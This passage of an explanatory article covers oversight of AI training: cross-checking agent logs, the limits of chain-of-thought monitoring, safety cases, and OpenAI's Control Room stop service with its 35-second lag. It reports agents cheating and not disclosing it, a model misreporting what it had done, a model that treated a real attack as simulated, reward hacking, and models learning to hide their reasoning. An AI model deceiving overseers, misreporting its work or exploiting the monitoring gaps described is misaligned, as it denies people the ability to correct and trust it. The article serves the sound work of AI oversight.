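The test results also depend on which logs the tester checks. The harness records the agent's tool calls, so its log would contain `bash reset.sh` but not the 200 deletions that the script attempts. The database, the hosting company and the repository keep their own records. If the database's record shows a deletion with no matching tool call, the agent may have used a script, or somebody else may have used its account. If the harness's log shows a tool call with no matching effect, the call may have failed or the system's record may be incomplete.

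The agent's own report can't replace this comparison. Most of the agents that cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment never clearly explained the conflict. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Even a model's written reasoning is hard to interpret. In one of the July incidents, Anthropic's model reasoned early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic suspects motivated reasoning, but hasn't established whether the models knowingly ignored signs that the internet was real. It is now rerunning the models in altered environments and examining their internal workings, because the transcripts alone don't settle the question.

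Written reasoning is still worth monitoring because it can give early warning, as OpenAI's replay showed. But a model can leave out what it intends, so harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that its intentions are harmless. Monitoring may also stop being useful if training rewards a model for how its reasoning reads, because the model may learn to hide what it is doing. OpenAI therefore recommends not showing the reasoning to automated graders. Anthropic found that it had accidentally used the reasoning in a fraction of its training runs.

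### Safety cases: a gate before training

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

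A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't harm anyone outside the company. It would support this with narrower claims: the model can't reach the internet, a monitor would detect it within 15 minutes if it did, and staff could then stop the run within a minute. Each claim needs evidence, such as results from attempted escapes, planted violations and timed drills.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

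Under OpenAI's guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers review the case, and each can veto the run. The people in charge of training are accountable for the case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

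Like a release gate, a required safety case stops work until somebody has accepted the evidence. Software can check much of what a release gate requires, such as a passing test. But a safety case is an argument that people have to judge, and they can accept a bad one. In June, OpenAI could have pointed to a tested sandbox, and a safety case built on it might well have looked convincing.

A safety case also has to come before release, because a model in training already runs code and uses tools, whereas a release gate assumes that a change does little harm before it reaches production. Managers can use a hash to check that a program hasn't changed since they approved it, but training is meant to change the model, so they need to renew their approval as the run continues.

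Rolling back a model in training, like rolling back released software, does not repair damage to outside systems. In February, for example, Anthropic rolled back a model after noticing signs of reward hacking, discarding three days of training and resuming from an earlier copy, which would not have undone any damage the model had caused elsewhere.

Since October, OpenAI has turned part of its proposal into hard enforcement. In November it introduced Control Room, a service described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Every research job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after an instruction to stop, because that software caches recent approvals.

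Control Room fails closed, so models cannot get requests through while it is down. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Control Room can confirm that somebody approved a safety case, but not that its argument is sound.

The approach now extends beyond training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it goes to customers. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with proof that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

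Everyone with a veto under the September guidelines works for OpenAI, which wants to train the model. OpenAI has partly addressed this through agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments are meant to complement the safety cases. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

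OpenAI has not published how often its Control Room service has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.
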